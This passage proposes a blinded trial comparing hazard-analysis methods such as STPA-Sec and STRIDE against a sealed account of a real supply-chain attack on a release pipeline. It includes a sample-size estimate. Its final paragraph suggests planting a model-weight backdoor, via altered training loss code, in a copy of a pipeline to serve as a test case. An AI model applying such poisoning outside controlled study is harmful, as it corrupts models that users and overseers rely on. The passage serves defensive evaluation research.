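*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests judging a method by comparing its findings with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime, and notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. In a nuclear power study published by the NRC, by contrast, teams used different methods to analyse how control-room crews would perform set actions during an accident. Real crews then carried out those actions in a simulator in Halden, Norway, giving researchers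 data to check the analyses against.

A similar trial would work for release pipelines. The organisers would need an incident that a company had investigated but not yet disclosed, since most specialists have heard of the LiteLLM attack. They would give every team the pipeline's settings, permissions and release rules from the day before the attack. They would randomly assign teams to STPA-Sec, its data-flow version, STRIDE or no set method, and allow each the same number of hours. The teams with no set method would show how much experience alone achieves. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would compare its findings with the sealed account of the attack. They would read only each team's top 20 entries, so that a team could not score well by listing everything.

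If STRIDE teams found a given step of the attack 40% of the time and STPA-Sec teams found it 70% of the time, such a trial would need about 40 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Testing several incidents would reduce that number. Using language models whose training data ended before the incident would also reduce it, since each could repeat the analysis many times, but the result might not hold for human analysts.

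For altered weights, no known incident could supply the sealed account, so the organisers would have to plant the attack themselves, for example by putting loss code like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's into a copy of a working pipeline.
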